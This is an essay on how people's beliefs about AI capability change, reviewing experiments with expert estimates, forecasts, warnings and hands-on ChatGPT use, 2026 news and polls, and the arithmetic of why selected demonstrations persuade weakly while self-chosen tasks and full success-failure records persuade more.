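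In February 2026, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) recorded a change in its writer's view of AI capability. The post discussed a remark by Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea. The blogger didn't disagree, but admitted that a few months earlier they would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem, which was no longer true.

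The blogger's old belief was about a specific thing AI had never done, so one theorem was enough to refute it. Hairer's is harder to refute because people can argue about whether an idea is genuinely new.

### Telling people what experts think

Most people will never see AI solve a problem they have worked on for years. An easier way to change their beliefs is to tell them what experts think, and researchers have tried this in several randomised experiments.

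In the most informative study, *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked 1,736 German tax advisers what share of the core tasks in four jobs a computer could already do. A random three-quarters of them then saw some or all of their guesses next to estimates from the research institute of Germany's employment agency. The rest saw only their own guesses. Everyone guessed again. The table shows the result for those who saw all four estimates.

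| Job | Institute's estimate | Average rise in advisers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 9.3 points |

The control group hardly changed its answers, so the rise came from the information, not from being asked twice. Advisers who saw figures for only two of the jobs also raised their estimates for the other two.

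Tax advisers resisted the institute's figure most when it concerned their own job. If they had taken it seriously, those whose estimates were furthest below it should have raised them the most. This happened with their estimates for clerks and assistants, but Brüll and colleagues found no clear sign of it with their estimates for tax advisers. Perhaps people know the complications of their own work best, or perhaps they don't like to think of it as something a machine could do.

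An adviser who agrees with the institute may still be wrong about generative AI, because the institute's estimates count every core task equally and cover anything a computer could do, including bookkeeping that ordinary software has handled for years. Some advisers may also have deferred to the experts only temporarily, since they gave their second answer on the next screen.

Advisers who saw the estimates changed their beliefs, but they didn't change their plans to hire or dismiss people or the number of jobs they advertised. They did become more interested in training their staff and adopting AI. This makes sense if they thought AI would help their clerks serve more clients.

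*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) found a similar pattern among German workers, who on average underestimated how much of their own occupation machines could do. Giving them an expert estimate made them more concerned about their professional future.

Forecasts with specific dates have been less persuasive. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 US adults. Some read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), those who read a forecast expected automation sooner and were more worried about unemployment, but the effects were small. Menon and Zhang called people's beliefs "stubborn".

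Oddly, the 2060 forecast was the only one that clearly made people more worried about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that it may have seemed more credible than the 2026 forecast. If so, people who ignored the 2026 forecast were sensible, because in mid-2026 the best agent still failed at more than four in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Warnings and short readings

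Warnings can change how people feel about AI without changing what they expect it to do. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, 97 people answered questions about AI before and after reading articles about its catastrophic risks. After reading, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing.

But their views on whether AI would replace human workers didn't change much. Hou and colleagues combined six questions on this, including whether AI would be as good as doctors and teachers in 10–20 years. The results were about seven times as likely if the articles had no effect on these answers as if they had one. So a campaigner could make people more afraid of AI without changing how capable they expect it to become.

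Specialists' beliefs may be even harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with machine learning experience rated statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their answers significantly.

### Letting people try it

Shumer advised people to use AI for real work to see what it can do. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested a brief version of this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of the participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

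Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. But it didn't make them more likely to think a machine would take their job within five years.

Most of those who used ChatGPT found it useful, so they probably weren't dismissing it as a toy. Haslberger and colleagues think they saw how it could help them but didn't consider whether it could replace them. The tasks may also have been too easy to teach them much. The researchers had designed the tasks so that a person could answer perfectly without AI, which gave ChatGPT no chance to do something its users couldn't.

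The experiment is also a limited test of whether trying AI corrects people's beliefs. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts (though 23% said they never used them), so complete beginners might have been more impressed. The researchers asked about attitudes only at the end, and compared the two groups. They asked about jobs and benefits, not which tasks ChatGPT could do.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which people used Microsoft's Copilot for two work tasks. It measured how their beliefs changed, but only from the end of the first task to the end of the second. By the end of the first task, everyone had already learned something about Copilot.

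Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment comes closest to measuring beliefs before and after a demonstration. People changed their estimates after seeing ChatGPT solve or fail a single problem, which shows that beliefs can change within minutes. None of these experiments tested whether watching an agent build a piece of software would change what someone expects of AI in general, or showed people METR's trend and then asked about next year's models.

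It is also unclear how long these changes last. The tax advisers gave their new estimates within minutes of seeing the institute's, and Hou and colleagues' readers answered in the same session. Someone who raises an estimate by 13 points may have forgotten it a few days later. LEAP is much better in this respect because it questioned the same people again after nine months, but its results don't show which of the many things they saw in between changed their minds.

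### News and public attention in 2026

People also learn about AI from the news and social media. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, from the two years after ChatGPT came out. The coverage was mostly positive and became more so. It tended to describe isolated cases, such as one person's experience with a chatbot, and seldom explained that the models generate their answers instead of looking them up.

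Coverage like this could easily mislead people. A viewer who sees a chatbot spot a rare disease has to guess what else it can do, and the experiments on such guesses suggest she may guess badly. The lack of explanation in the coverage also fits Searchlight's finding that most Americans don't know how a chatbot produces its replies. But Zhou and colleagues studied the coverage, not its audience, so they can't show that it caused the confusion. Health coverage may also be unusual, and their material ends in December 2024.

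In September 2026, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI's risks surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, cited by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

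We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the concern was new, but some of it had probably been growing for a while. In mid-September, Gallup's Lydia Saad reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Views on the pace of AI seem to have changed much less. The share who thought it was moving too fast was almost the same in Pew's February survey as in the October AP-NORC poll (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The wording and samples differed, which could hide a small change, but there is no sign of a big one.

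People can worry about AI and still worry much more about other things. At the end of 2025, fewer than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. That figure predates the September news, so it can't show whether the news made a difference. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities just before the midterm elections.

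None of these polls included questions about what AI can do, so they can't show whether people's beliefs about it became more accurate. Someone may have learned from reading about the Navier–Stokes proof that AI is now better at mathematics than he had thought possible, but a poll about concern would miss this if the news didn't worry him.

### Why impressive demonstrations fail to persuade

If one theorem can change a blogger's mind, it seems odd that so many people shrug off AI's successes. Often they have decent reasons.

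One reason people discount demonstrations is that they suspect someone chose the best result. Suppose a viewer thinks a model can do either 90% of tasks of a certain kind or only 10%, and considers the two equally likely. A company then shows her one success. If she assumes it made ten attempts and kept the best, even the poor model would have had a 65% chance of producing at least one success. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence, and it is reasonable for her to change her mind only a little. Her belief in the good model should rise from 50% to about 61%.

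People may also doubt what a company says about AI capability because they don't trust the company. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% who trust independent experts. Someone could distrust a company's decisions and still believe its test results, but people who suspect Anthropic is trying to sell them something will probably discount both.

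A dispute about how AI companies behave can also make people doubt what AI can do. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes an open letter in which 25 leading mathematicians complained that AI companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. That week, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had built on his unpublished work with an Anthropic colleague, which OpenAI denies. The signatories object to how companies use AI and to what this may do to mathematics, though they don't deny that AI has solved major problems. But someone who can't follow the proofs, and sees only that mathematicians are angry with OpenAI, could easily conclude that the results are fake.

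People can also accept that AI did something and then decide that it didn't take intelligence, a habit called the AI effect. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader dismisses language models as "piles of statistical inferences" that will never be intelligent. The reader argues that calculators should have taught us this long ago, because they solve equations without any intelligence.

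The calculator argument is good, but it only addresses what to call the ability. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can do so whatever we call it. Another reader in the same discussion makes this point and suggests arguing about how effective AI systems are at particular tasks instead of how intelligent they are.

### What makes a demonstration credible

The viewer in the example above would learn far more if she chose the task herself and watched the model try it once. A poor model would succeed only 10% of the time, so one success should raise her belief that the model is good from 50% to 90%, and one failure should lower it to 10%.

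Her choice of task matters too, because an easy question would teach her little. She should pick something from her own work that took her an afternoon last month and that she knows well enough to spot a mistake. Writing down beforehand what result would impress her would also help, because a success is harder to explain away once she has agreed to count it.

Companies can make their demonstrations more credible by including the failures. If the company in the example showed all ten attempts and nine worked, the viewer could be practically certain that the model was the good one, despite seeing it fail. She would also know not to count on it working every time.

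OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematical papers, three of which were later withdrawn, according to The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*. A release of that size is much better evidence than a single paper, and anyone can check the papers for mistakes. But to work out how reliable the system is, people would also need to know how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

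Independent checks help when people can't judge the work themselves. A computer-checked proof is the best kind, because nobody has to trust OpenAI. Most work can't be checked this way, so people have to rely on testers who choose their own tasks and don't depend on the company for money or permission to publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't fully meet that standard, because Anthropic could redact evidence. Readers still have to trust METR for much of the assessment, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

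None of the experiments compared these kinds of demonstration, so the argument for them is mostly arithmetic. A viewer who reasons differently from the one in the example might be more impressed by a single spectacular video than by a careful table of successes and failures, but would probably learn less from the video.
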